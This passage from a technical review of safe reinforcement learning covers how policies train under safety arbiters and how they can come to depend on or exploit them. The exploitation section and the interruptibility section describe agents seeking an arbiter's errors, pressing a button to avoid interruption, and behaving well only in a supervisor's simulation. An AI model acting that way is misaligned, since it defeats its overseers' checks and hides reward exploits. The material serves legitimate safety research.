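The policy failed in almost two thirds of the tasks, yet adding it did not lower the success rate of either solver, because the arbiter rejected its bad routes. On maps with a few large obstacles, the policy solved most tasks itself, and the mean time with model predictive control fell from 3.4 to 1.5 seconds. In long corridors with alternating barriers, the policy rarely succeeded, and the combination was slightly slower than the solver alone. The accepted routes were longer than the solver's or passed closer to obstacles, since the check only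 tests whether a route works.

The system computes a confidence score for the policy. The researchers considered using it to decide when a rejected route would make a good starting point for the solver, but dropped the idea because the score did not predict feasibility reliably enough. Starting the solver from every rejected route did not help either, and on maps with concave traps it reduced successful rescues from 331 to 311 out of 364.

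The policy also trained on the solver's successful routes. After five rounds, the share of new tasks it solved alone rose from 36.3% to 49.5% when the routes came from the barrier filter, but only from 25.8% to 30.3% when they came from model predictive control, whose long detours are harder to imitate.

The check is only as accurate as the map and the motion model, which were exact in these tests. If the solver finds no satisfactory route in time, the arbiter returns the policy's best proposal, even though it failed the check. This does not affect a benchmark score, but a real robot should stop instead.

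## Theory of how a policy learns under an arbiter

The safety proofs for shields and Simplex hold for every policy, so a designer can't use them to predict which policy training will produce. The arbiter could keep the policy from learning to do its task well, or the policy could learn to do it only with the arbiter's help. There is a proof that rules out the first problem, but it does not rule out the second.

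### The arbiter as part of the environment

If an arbiter changes a proposed action, the learning algorithm receives the reward and the next state that follow from the substitute. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the action the machine executes when the policy proposes *a* in state *s*. The algorithm then learns in an environment with these transitions and rewards:

```
P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))
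```

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) treats the safety filter as part of the environment and calls the result the *filtered* Markov decision process. In the car example, the car is 50 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, and the arbiter replaces any unsafe proposal with full braking. Whether the policy proposes holding speed or full braking, one second later the car is 32.5 m from the obstacle and travelling at 15 m/s, so the two actions are equivalent in this state.

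Alshiekh and colleagues used this view to show that an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary Markov decision processes also does so under a shield. One of their two conditions is that the learner must have access to the shield's internal state, unless the environment's state already determines it. In the water tank, for example, whether the shield allows the valve to close at 50 litres depends on how long the valve has been open. For a learner that observes only the water level, the same proposal would have different effects for no visible reason.

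The argument also requires that the shield's way of choosing substitutes not change, so it doesn't apply to the adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues until they stop changing.

In a simulation of the tank, two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, reached an optimal policy with and without a shield, but they needed much less time with one.

### Rewarding a blocked proposal

When the arbiter replaces a proposal, the learner can credit the reward to the substitute, because that is the action the machine executed. It is less obvious what the learner should record for the proposal itself. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two rules:

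- **Penalty.** The blocked proposal gets a negative reward, so the learner finds out that it was unsafe without the machine ever executing it.
- **Same reward.** The blocked proposal gets whatever reward the substitute earned.

Under the same-reward rule, an optimal policy can propose unsafe actions. At 95 litres, for example, the tank's shield replaces "open" with "stay closed". If staying closed is the best choice there, both proposals lead to the same water level and reward, so "open" is also optimal. The policy never has to learn the difference, which Alshiekh and colleagues accept because the shield stays in place after training.

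Under the penalty rule, a policy that has the same information as the arbiter and could have proposed the substitute itself always earns more reward by doing so than by being corrected. This describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so they keep the shield in this case too.

A penalty can also make the policy worse at its task, as it did in their grid experiment. An algorithm that explores at random near the limit will sometimes cross it, and each penalty lowers the apparent value of being near the limit. If the best route runs along the limit, the learner may settle for a longer one.

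### The optimality theorem

Many researchers have assumed that an arbiter limits what a policy can learn. Oh and colleagues proved that this need not happen if the arbiter is a *perfect filter*. Such a filter has two properties in every state of the largest invariant safe set:

1. It executes only actions that keep the system in that set.
2. It leaves every proposal that already does so unchanged.

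The theorem has three parts. First, the system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the policy proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes of this type also converges in the filtered one. Third, if the trained policy is within ε of the best achievable value in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the value of the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

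The first part follows by induction, as it did for shields. The second follows from existing convergence proofs, which apply because the filtered process is a Markov decision process with fixed transitions and bounded rewards.

The third part compares two equations for the best achievable value V(*s*). Let A be the set of all actions and K(*s*) the set of actions that keep the system in the largest safe set:

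```
filtered:      V(s) = max over a in A of      r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)]

safe actions:  V(s) = max over a in K(s) of   r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]
```

In the upper equation, *s*′ is the state that follows φ(*s*, *a*). By the first property of the filter, φ(*s*, *a*) is always in K(*s*), and by the second, every action in K(*s*) is φ(*s*, *a*) for some *a*. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same outcomes. Because γ is below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal. The policy and filter together execute the same actions and earn the same reward in both processes, which completes the proof.

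The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every training episode starts in the safe set.
- Transitions and rewards do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and stays the same throughout.
- The algorithm's own conditions for convergence, such as sufficient exploration, also hold in the filtered process.

The perfect filter is the hardest of these to provide. According to Oh and colleagues, exact computation of the largest safe set by dynamic programming does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. If a stricter filter enforces a smaller invariant set, the same argument shows that the policy converges to the best behaviour within that set. For example, if an arbiter is designed for a car that brakes at 4 m/s² but the car can brake at 5 m/s², the policy can become very good at stopping in 50 m but will never learn to stop in 40 m. The theorem also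 puts no limit on how long training takes.

### Tests with an imperfect filter

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a two-wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the other it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The robot's state was too large for exact computation, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and an estimate of which states are safe, and built two filters from them.

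The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and permits the action only if the simulated robot comes to a safe standstill. The *value-based* filter relies on the learned estimate alone, which can be wrong. Oh and colleagues compared the two filters with a standard algorithm that ended each episode at the first violation and with a method that limits the expected number of violations.

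The robot broke no safety rules in any of the five training runs per task when it used the rollout-based filter. With the value-based filter it broke some, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. Policies trained under either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning and clearly raised the final reward, probably because fast driving near a wall causes many crashes during exploration. It barely changed the speed of learning in the goal task, where the shortest path is often free of obstacles.

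Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout-based filter rejects a safe action whenever the learned fallback fails to stop the robot within the simulated time, and the value-based filter lets some unsafe actions through. The experiments therefore show that filtered training can work well when the theorem's main assumption is only roughly true. The researchers tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best results, which makes it look somewhat better than it would on a new task.

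### An optimal policy that cannot brake

The theorem applies to the policy and filter together. To see what it permits for the policy alone, suppose the arbiter uses switching, with a backup that brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. As before, the arbiter lets the car hold its speed when it is 60 m or more from the obstacle. The car covers 20 m between decisions, so the arbiter starts to brake between 60 and 40 m from the obstacle.

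Suppose one policy always proposes to hold speed, and another proposes to hold speed when the obstacle is at least 60 m away and to brake fully to a stop when it is closer. Under the arbiter, the car behaves the same with either policy, so both earn the same under any reward that depends only on what the car does. If one is optimal, so is the other. Chance details such as the network's initial values determine which one training produces. Without the arbiter, the first policy drives into the obstacle at 20 m/s and the second stops in time. The first policy depends on the arbiter to avoid a collision, and this dependence is compatible with the theorem.

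Now suppose the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 m to stop. A third policy keeps a margin by braking from the first decision below 80 m.

| Policy | Braking starts at | Result with brakes of 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| always holds speed | 40 to 60 m | crashes if braking starts below 50 m |
| brakes at the arbiter's limit | 40 to 60 m | crashes if braking starts below 50 m |
| brakes below 80 m | 60 to 80 m | stops at least 10 m short |

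If all starting distances are equally likely, the first two policies crash in half of all approaches, at speeds of up to 9 m/s. The second policy can brake unaided, but this doesn't help because it brakes at the same limit as the arbiter. The third policy is safe because the arbiter's error never affects it.

But if the reward function also rewards speed, the third policy earns less in training than the other two because it slows down earlier. Optimising the reward then favours policies that use everything the arbiter permits. This is harmless if the filter is perfect, but if the filter is slightly wrong, the policy takes the car to the states where the error matters.

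Training can correct this if the error is present during training. A car that trains with 4 m/s² brakes will crash, receive a large negative reward, and learn to brake earlier. But if the designer builds the simulator and the arbiter from the same wrong model, no crash occurs in training, so the policy does not learn to keep a margin.

### Action aliasing

At 50 m, projection changes proposals to brake at 0, 1 and 2 m/s² all to 2.35 m/s², the gentlest permitted rate. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). With several controls, such as steering and braking, the proposals that projection maps to the same safe action lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, or in a wedge beyond a corner. The analysis assumes that the safe set is convex, so each proposal has only one nearest safe action.

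Aliasing matters because many algorithms improve a policy by shifting its output in the direction that raises Q, a critic's estimate of each action's future reward. Suppose the best action at 50 m is to brake at 3 m/s², but the policy proposes 1 m/s². A proposal of 1.1 m/s² would have exactly the same result, so nothing indicates that the policy should brake harder.

There are two ways to include the arbiter in this calculation. The designer can treat it as part of the environment, in which case the critic judges proposals. Or the designer can treat it as the last layer of the policy, in which case the critic judges only executed actions and the training program calculates the slope through the projection. Let *u* be the proposal and Φ(*u*) the executed action:

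```
Φ(u) = max(u, 2.35)

part of the environment:   slope = dQ(u)/du
part of the policy:        slope = dQ(Φ)/dΦ · dΦ/du
```

Below 2.35 m/s², a correct critic in the upper version is flat, so the slope is zero. In the lower version the critic rises towards 3, but dΦ/du is zero, so the product is zero too. A learned critic is never exactly correct, and in the upper version its small errors, or its extrapolation of a trend from the permitted actions, can still push the proposal back towards the safe set. In the lower version, the projection makes the product zero whatever the critic's errors.

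Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same best achievable value. They also prove that the two are identical in practice for a class of algorithms that draw actions at random and use a critic that rates only states. The versions differ when the policy is *deterministic*, meaning that it outputs a single action per state.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles to a goal, and managing the heating and electricity costs of a building. Each result comes from seven training runs. With random actions, the two versions gave the same results, as predicted. With deterministic policies, they did about equally well on the pendulum, but treating the arbiter as part of the environment was clearly better in the other three tasks. Several runs of the other version never converged.

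Aliasing also makes the policy more likely to depend on the arbiter. Once a proposal has moved into the blocked region, the reward no longer pulls it back, and later changes to the network can move it further in. Masking doesn't prevent this, because the network's preference for a forbidden action has no effect on what happens, so training doesn't correct it.

### What a penalty repairs

A common remedy for aliasing is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and the executed action:

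```
penalty = w · ‖u − Φ(u)‖²
```

The designer chooses the weight *w*. At 50 m, the penalty is 5.5*w* for a proposal to hold speed, 1.8*w* for braking at 1 m/s², and 0.12*w* for braking at 2 m/s². Because the blocked proposals are no longer equivalent, the policy has a gradient to follow back to the safe set.

The penalty's effect depends on where the designer applies it. If the designer subtracts it from the reward, the critic includes future penalties in its estimate. Braking at 2.35 m/s² avoids a penalty now, but it leaves the car at the edge of the safe set, where anything short of full braking triggers the arbiter one second later. The policy can therefore learn to brake harder immediately. If the designer instead adds the distance directly to the policy's loss, only the current step counts, and the policy has no reason to brake harder than 2.35 m/s².

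For the version with the arbiter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that estimates future penalties. This critic and the direct method both solved the convergence problems and improved deterministic policies in all four tasks. The better of the two always matched or outperformed the environment version with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The separate critic worked better in the three tasks where performance and safety were mostly aligned. The direct method did better in the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles.

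With random actions, penalties greatly improved results on the pendulum and quadrotor, slightly improved them on the building, and slightly worsened them on the obstacle task. In the environment version, large penalty weights made performance on the pendulum much worse. The main comparison uses the best of four weights for each method, so a designer who has to guess the weight should expect worse results.

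A distance penalty discourages the policy that always holds speed, but not the one that brakes exactly at the arbiter's limit. That policy never triggers an intervention, so it incurs no penalty, yet with a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² it still crashes in half of all approaches. To encourage a margin, a designer would also have to penalise closeness to the limit.

### Three ways to exploit an arbiter

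A policy **leans on the arbiter** when it leaves part of the task to it. For example, the car that always holds speed leaves the braking to the arbiter. Without a penalty, the policy does equally well whether it brakes or leaves braking to the arbiter, so training neither favours nor discourages leaning.

**Using the override as a manoeuvre** does save time. Suppose the policy can brake at no more than 3 m/s², for comfort, while the arbiter can brake at up to 5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the policy needs 67 m to stop the car and the arbiter needs 40 m. If the policy holds its speed until the arbiter steps in, the car covers the extra 27 m at full speed and stops about 1.3 seconds sooner. A policy rewarded for speed will therefore learn to trigger the emergency brake at every stop.

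The optimality theorem excludes this case because it requires every substitute to be an action the policy could have proposed itself. In practice, a backup controller may have stronger brakes, better sensors or a faster reaction than the policy. A badly designed reward can produce a similar gain. If it penalizes hard braking that the policy *proposes* but not braking by the arbiter, the policy earns more reward by letting the arbiter brake. A penalty on interventions deters this reliance on the arbiter only if it outweighs the gain.

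**Seeking the arbiter's errors** means steering towards states where the arbiter's model is wrong in the policy's favour. Suppose the designer has added a safety margin of 10 m, but in one lane the distance sensor reads 10 m too much. In that lane, the car can hold its speed for 10 m longer and still stop just in time. The policy gets more reward there, so it learns to change into that lane, and the car has no margin left when a wet road lengthens its stopping distance. The policy would learn to avoid the lane if the error caused frequent crashes in training, so the dangerous errors are those that increase reward in training and cause crashes only under other conditions.

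This form is the hardest to find by testing the arbiter on its own. An error that affects one state in a million looks negligible if the machine visits states at random, but a policy that gains from the error will return to that state repeatedly. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the arbiter was a learned network and the policy learned to produce inputs that the network misjudged.

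### Learners that ignore interruptions

Some algorithms do not adapt to an arbiter at all. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, studies this for a human operator who sometimes takes control, which has the same mathematical form as switching. In its example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it may start staying inside, although the operator never meant to discourage outdoor work.

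Orseau and Armstrong call a policy *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions during training, it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the goal as a policy that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. Such a policy would have no reason to trigger or evade the emergency brake.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it values the future. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows when the machine *executes* action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move this estimate towards a target:

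```
Q-learning:   r + γ · (highest Q of any action in s′)

Sarsa:        r + γ · (Q of the action executed in s′)

Safe Sarsa:   r + γ · (Q of an action the policy itself would choose in s′)
```

If an operator takes over in *s*′, the interruption affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the more rewarding option is worth 2 if nobody interferes, but it leads through a state where an operator steps in at least half the time, which lowers its value to at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to prefer a safer option worth 1.8, while Q-learning still prefers the first. A small modification of Sarsa, which they call Safe Sarsa, removes this difference.

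The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if an operator always intervenes in a certain state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each interruption fail with a small probability that shrinks to zero over time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adopts the same condition for systems with several learners.

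A safety arbiter makes this condition hard to meet. If the arbiter always blocks holding speed at 50 m, the learner never observes the outcome of that action, so Q(50 m, hold) never changes from its initial value. If that value is high, the policy will keep proposing to hold speed. The learner needs another source of information about the blocked action, such as the simulated outcomes that Phan and colleagues used in Neural Simplex.

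The result also depends on which action the training program records. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the arbiter. If it records the proposal, as in the filtered process of Oh and colleagues, the arbiter becomes part of the environment and Q-learning adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can make this choice deliberately, as long as the arbiter's response depends only on the current state and the proposal.

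They illustrate the consequences with a supervisor who tests a policy in simulation before allowing it to act. The policy first chooses between a simulated task, worth 0 if it completes the task honestly and 1 if it exploits a flaw in the reward, and a real one, worth 2 or 3. If it chooses the real task, the supervisor checks how it would behave in the simulation and aborts the run, at a cost of 3, if it would exploit the flaw there. The results were the same in all 100 training runs for each algorithm:

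| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward for chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Safe Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | real | completes honestly | exploits | 3 |

*Evolution strategies* try out many variants of a policy and keep changes that raise the total reward. They found the one combination that passes the check and then exploits the flaw in the reward. This is the third form of exploitation, in which the supervisor's model assumes that behaviour in simulation predicts behaviour in reality, and the policy gets the most reward where that assumption is false. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa got the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they make the flaw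 obvious to the supervisor.

Two further tests showed that indifference to changes in the policy's actions also has a drawback. In one, the policy could press a button that prevented interruptions. Policies trained with Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed it, while those trained with the two indifferent algorithms, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, did not. In the other, the policy could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The Q-learning and Safe Sarsa policies drank it, because an algorithm that does not account for changes to the policy's actions also does not account for damage the policy does to itself. The Sarsa and evolution strategies policies did not drink it.

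Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a better policy can be made safely interruptible. Evolution strategies, which search this way, are not safely interruptible in their plain form. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy step by step towards higher reward, as also lacking this property, though a simple modification sometimes helps. A policy trained with either method is therefore likely to adapt to the arbiter.

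## Training experiments on dependence and exploitation

In theory, training can produce a policy that does its task perfectly under an arbiter and crashes without one. In a *removal test*, researchers train a policy under an arbiter, then run it once with the arbiter and once without. If the policy does much worse alone, it depends on the arbiter. Determining whether training under the arbiter caused the dependence also requires a comparison with policies trained without one.

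### 880 trained policies

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran ablation tests on 880 policies in three simulated tasks. One task is to keep a pendulum upright. The other two are to dock one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m away and must come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s; arriving faster counts as a crash. The arbiter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

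The study used two learning algorithms and four arbiters. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is *on-policy*, so it learns only from actions its current policy chose. SAC (soft actor-critic) is *off-policy* and can also learn from other actions. Two of the arbiters switch to a backup controller and two use projection. One of each kind is *explicit* and uses a formula for the safe set worked out in advance, while the other is *implicit* and simulates the backup controller instead. The pendulum task used only implicit switching. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten policies from different random seeds for each combination and training method, and tested each policy 100 times.

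The largest drop in docking success with a switching arbiter came in the two-dimensional task with PPO and implicit switching:

| Training | Success with arbiter | Success without | Steps over the speed limit per episode, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| arbiter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| arbiter, interventions penalised | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| arbiter, learning from corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |
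| no arbiter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| no arbiter, speeding penalised | 91% | 93% | 1 |

Policies trained under the arbiter without a penalty succeeded in 92% of episodes with the arbiter and 34% without it. Policies that had never trained with an arbiter showed almost as large a gap, 73% with one and 27% without, and were no better on their own, so training under the arbiter can't explain most of the drop. The reward is a more likely cause, because neither group lost any reward for speeding and so neither learned to respect the limit. Policies that did lose reward for speeding learned to respect it, and the arbiter made almost no difference to them.

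Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only during training with an arbiter. Their own figures contradict this if dependence is measured by the drop in success.

In the pendulum task, PPO policies trained with the arbiter succeeded every time, even after it was removed, unless they had learned from corrected actions. When the arbiter was removed in three-dimensional docking with implicit switching, success fell only from 50% to 44% for policies trained without a penalty and rose from 89% to 92% for policies trained with one. The penalised policies triggered the arbiter about once in 1,000 episodes, so removing it had almost no effect on them.

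### Differences between arbiters, algorithms and seeds

The type of arbiter also seemed to matter. These are the PPO results for two-dimensional docking, with the success rate under the arbiter first and the rate without it second:

| Arbiter | No penalty | Interventions penalised | Steps over the limit without arbiter, after penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit switching | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 1 |
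| implicit switching | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 148 |
| explicit projection | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 153 |
| implicit projection | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 156 |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend explicit switching. They suggest that it leaves the policy more freedom to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment, whereas projection keeps steering the policy away from the boundary.

Success rates can hide dependence, however. Policies trained with explicit switching and no penalty docked almost as often without the arbiter as with it, but without it they broke the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. They probably broke it often with the arbiter too. Their average test reward under the arbiter was −22.5, whereas a clean docking scores about 2, and each step over the limit lowers the reward by at least 0.1.

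The ranking of arbiters is also uncertain because results varied widely between batches of runs. For each of the four comparisons, the study trained a separate batch of policies without an arbiter or penalty. When tested without the arbiter, these batches had average success rates of 47%, 37%, 27% and 20%. Some differences between arbiters may be just as random. The drops within a row are more reliable because they compare the same policies with and without the arbiter. But some of the ten policies became dependent and others did not, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the random seed.

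Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that dependence is more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC docked in at most 6% of two-dimensional episodes, so its success rate had almost no room to fall. The experiments reused reward settings chosen for PPO. SAC policies trained under explicit switching without a penalty broke the speed limit on about 400 steps per episode once the arbiter was removed.

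### A shield removed from a game of Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports that training under a shield made policies perform worse without it. The experiment used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. While the snake moves along a corridor, a probabilistic shield computes the collision risk of each exit at the next crossing and blocks exits whose risk is above a threshold.

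The reward encouraged attacks on the other snake, which are risky. In two of the four training set-ups, the policy also lost 100 points for every blocked action, as much as for losing a game. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with a strict one:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
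| shield, 1% threshold, blocked actions penalised | 776 | 919 |
| shield, 50% threshold, blocked actions penalised | 741 | 925 |

When playing without a shield, the policy that had never trained with one failed to win 130 games, and the policy trained under the strict shield failed to win 302. With a shield in place, the training method made little difference.

The result probably differs from the docking result because the reward here included a penalty for collisions. A policy trained without a shield crashed, lost 100 points and learned to avoid crashing. The shield prevented those crashes, so a policy trained with it did not learn to avoid them. In the docking runs without a penalty, speeding did not lower the reward, so the policy would not have learned to avoid it even without the arbiter.

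Penalising blocked actions closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a blocked action often comes several moves before the possible collision, which makes the rule harder to learn than if the penalty followed the crash. They conclude that a policy trained under a shield should keep using it. Playing 1,000 games measures each policy accurately, but it doesn't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

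### Replacement, projection and masking

In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking and needed fewer interventions. They found that higher reward and fewer interventions usually went together.

One possible reason is that the methods lead the policy to try different actions. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the permitted set, so the policy repeatedly tries boundary actions and tries fewer from the interior. Random replacement is equally likely to choose any safe action. Masking rescales the policy's choices to fit the permitted set without changing how the policy explores. But the masking method for continuous actions requires the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the full range of actions, which can exclude many safe actions.

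The intervention rate only roughly measures how much a policy depends on the arbiter. A policy that triggers the arbiter once per flight may still crash if the arbiter doesn't correct that one action. Only a rate of exactly zero is conclusive, because removing the arbiter would then have changed nothing in the tested episodes.

### Waiting longer between actions

A policy can also benefit from an arbiter without triggering it. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it. The reward includes a bonus for longer intervals because they save computing and communication. The arbiter predicts the state at the end of the interval. If the machine would tilt too far, a backup controller takes over for the shortest possible interval and the policy loses 100 points.

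When controlling a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a drone flying in a vertical plane, the policies waited 1.45 to 3.51 times as long between actions as a classical method that calculates each safe interval. They acted often when the machine was unstable and waited when it was nearly balanced. A controller that acted at a fixed interval equal to the policies' average lost control within about 1 to 2.5 seconds.

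The longer intervals made control looser. Measured over a whole episode, the pendulum's tilt was about 23 times as large as with the classical method. As the theory predicts, the policy chose long intervals where the arbiter allowed them, because the reward favoured them.

When Haroon and colleagues trained policies without the arbiter or its penalty, the intervals were 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter. This shows that the arbiter helped training, but it doesn't test the effect of removing the arbiter after training, because those policies never had one. The best policies trained with SAC triggered no interventions in the tests, so they would have behaved the same there without the arbiter.

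These policies could still need an arbiter under other conditions. On the cart, one of the best policies normally triggered the arbiter in about 0.04% of steps. When the researchers reduced the mass by 30%, the rate rose to 13.9%. The arbiter kept every episode safe, but a removal test at the original mass would not have revealed how much the policy relied on it at the reduced mass.

In one variant, the policy did depend heavily on the backup. This variant fixed the pendulum's interval near its maximum and let the policy learn only the commands. The arbiter overrode the policy in 80.6% of steps, so the backup did most of the balancing. A penalty of 100 points per override did not prevent this, apparently because the policy had no good way to balance the pendulum at that interval.

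### Margins that fail after training

An arbiter that uses an approximate model needs a safety margin large enough to cover the model's errors. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) shows how such a margin can fail once the policy starts to learn. The arbiter is a projection based on a *Koopman model*, which approximates a nonlinear system by linear equations in more variables. Kushwaha and Biron fitted the model to flights by a data-collection policy and chose a margin that covered 95% of the model's errors on other flights by the same policy.

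On trained policies, the margin covered far fewer errors. Median coverage was 31% for a drone tracking a path in three dimensions. Coverage was only 3% for the worst drone policy and 0.2% for one policy for the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. On two drone tasks, coverage was lowest for the policies whose actions differed most from those in the original data.

The cause was the data-collection policy, which responded to each state in nearly the same way every time. Only about 3% of the variation in its commands was random noise independent of the state, so the fitting program could barely separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that prompted it. The model even got the direction of the effect wrong for one of the drone's four motors. It still predicted the original flights well, and testing it on more flights of the same kind could not reveal the error.

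Recalculating the margin on a very different policy's flights restored coverage but made the margin 5 to 13 times as large. For the altitude rules, this used up much of the power the motors had to correct the drone. Adding more random noise during data collection worked better, raising median coverage on the drone tasks to between 88% and 96%.

The study also found a severe case of action aliasing, where many proposals lead to the same executed action. In the cart task, 4 of 10 training runs never learned to balance the pole. In one of them, the arbiter turned 55% of all possible commands into a single action, and the critic gave every command nearly the same rating. Penalizing the size of the arbiter's correction restored the differences between ratings, and all four runs then learned the task.

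### Has a policy exploited an arbiter's errors?

The strongest hint comes from two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, which had to stay below a speed limit. Policies trained without a safety rule broke the limit on 98% and 88% of steps and earned much more reward, so speeding clearly increases reward. The arbiter's model was poor for both robots, so Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin during training to match the errors each policy encountered. With this adjustment, the policies broke the limit on 0.0% and 2.4% of steps, compared with 72.3% and 31.9% with the original margin.

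These policies ended up in states where the arbiter was wrong, and they earned reward for being there. But this does not prove that the reward led them to the errors. The model was accurate only near the original data, so a policy that had only learned to run differently would also have encountered large errors.

A decisive experiment would plant a known error in an otherwise exact arbiter and train two groups of policies, one for which the error increases reward and one for which it doesn't affect reward. If the first group visited the faulty states more often than the second, the added reward must be the reason. None of the experiments described so far was designed this way.

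The docking study's results are also easy to misread. The explicit switching arbiter apparently let policies exceed the speed limit. Policies trained without that arbiter collected just as large a speeding penalty when they ran under it, so they didn't need to learn the flaw. Policies trained under it without a penalty reached the target in about half as many steps as penalised ones, but this isn't clear evidence that they had learned to exploit it.

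The clearest demonstration so far is the small task by Langlois and Everitt, in which evolution strategies learned to behave well in a supervisor's simulation and exploit the reward in reality. Langlois and Everitt had built the flaw into the task. Their result establishes that learning can find and use an arbiter's error. The claim that this often happens with realistic arbiters for drones or cars is an inference from the theory and from results like those for the running robots.

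### Do penalties work?

Penalising interventions is the best-supported remedy. On the drone in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, it gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The penalised policies also achieved higher reward than policies trained without an arbiter. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, penalised drone policies were rarely unsafe with the arbiter switched off. On each task, at most 2.1% of episodes were unsafe on average, and the worst policy was unsafe in 4.0%. This is a good result for training, but the drone still needs its arbiter at these rates.

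The docking results show that a penalised policy can learn to reach the target yet still depend on the arbiter to keep it within the speed limit. After training with either projection arbiter, penalised policies docked in more than three quarters of episodes without the arbiter, but they broke the speed limit on about 150 steps per episode.

The size of the penalty may explain part of this. In the docking tasks, each step with an intervention deducted 0.001 points, and a successful docking earned 1. At that rate, 137 interventions, the average for unpenalised policies under implicit switching, would have lowered the score by only 0.14 points. Speeding deducted at least 0.1 per step, but a policy under an effective arbiter never incurs that penalty because it never speeds. This could be why policies seemed to learn the limit better under an arbiter that let some speeding through, such as explicit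 switching. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, so the explanation remains untested.

Larger penalties are not always better. On the cart, a weight of 0.3 restored all the stalled runs, but one run recovered only partially with a weight of 1. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that in other tasks a policy might find an unintended way to avoid the penalty, or might learn to avoid interventions and neglect its task.

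### Learning from the arbiter's actions

A designer can record the arbiter's substitute as if the policy had chosen it, instead of penalising the blocked proposal. This worked badly with PPO. In two-dimensional docking, the resulting policies succeeded in at most 2% of episodes even with the arbiter. In the pendulum task without the arbiter, they let the pendulum fall after an average of 65 of 200 steps. PPO's updates rely on the recorded actions having come from the policy, and the substitutes did not. SAC doesn't have this requirement, and SAC policies trained in the same way kept the pendulum upright without the arbiter.

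The effect of learning from corrected actions also depends on the type of arbiter. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, such learning helped with projection but hurt with replacement. A projected action is usually close to the one the policy proposed, so the policy might have chosen it anyway, whereas a random replacement can be far away. Krasowski and colleagues advise using corrected actions only with off-policy algorithms, though even these can fail, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum test showed.

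*Distillation* applies a similar idea after training. A new policy, the student, learns to imitate the actions that the old policy and its arbiter produced together. If this worked perfectly, the student would not need the arbiter.

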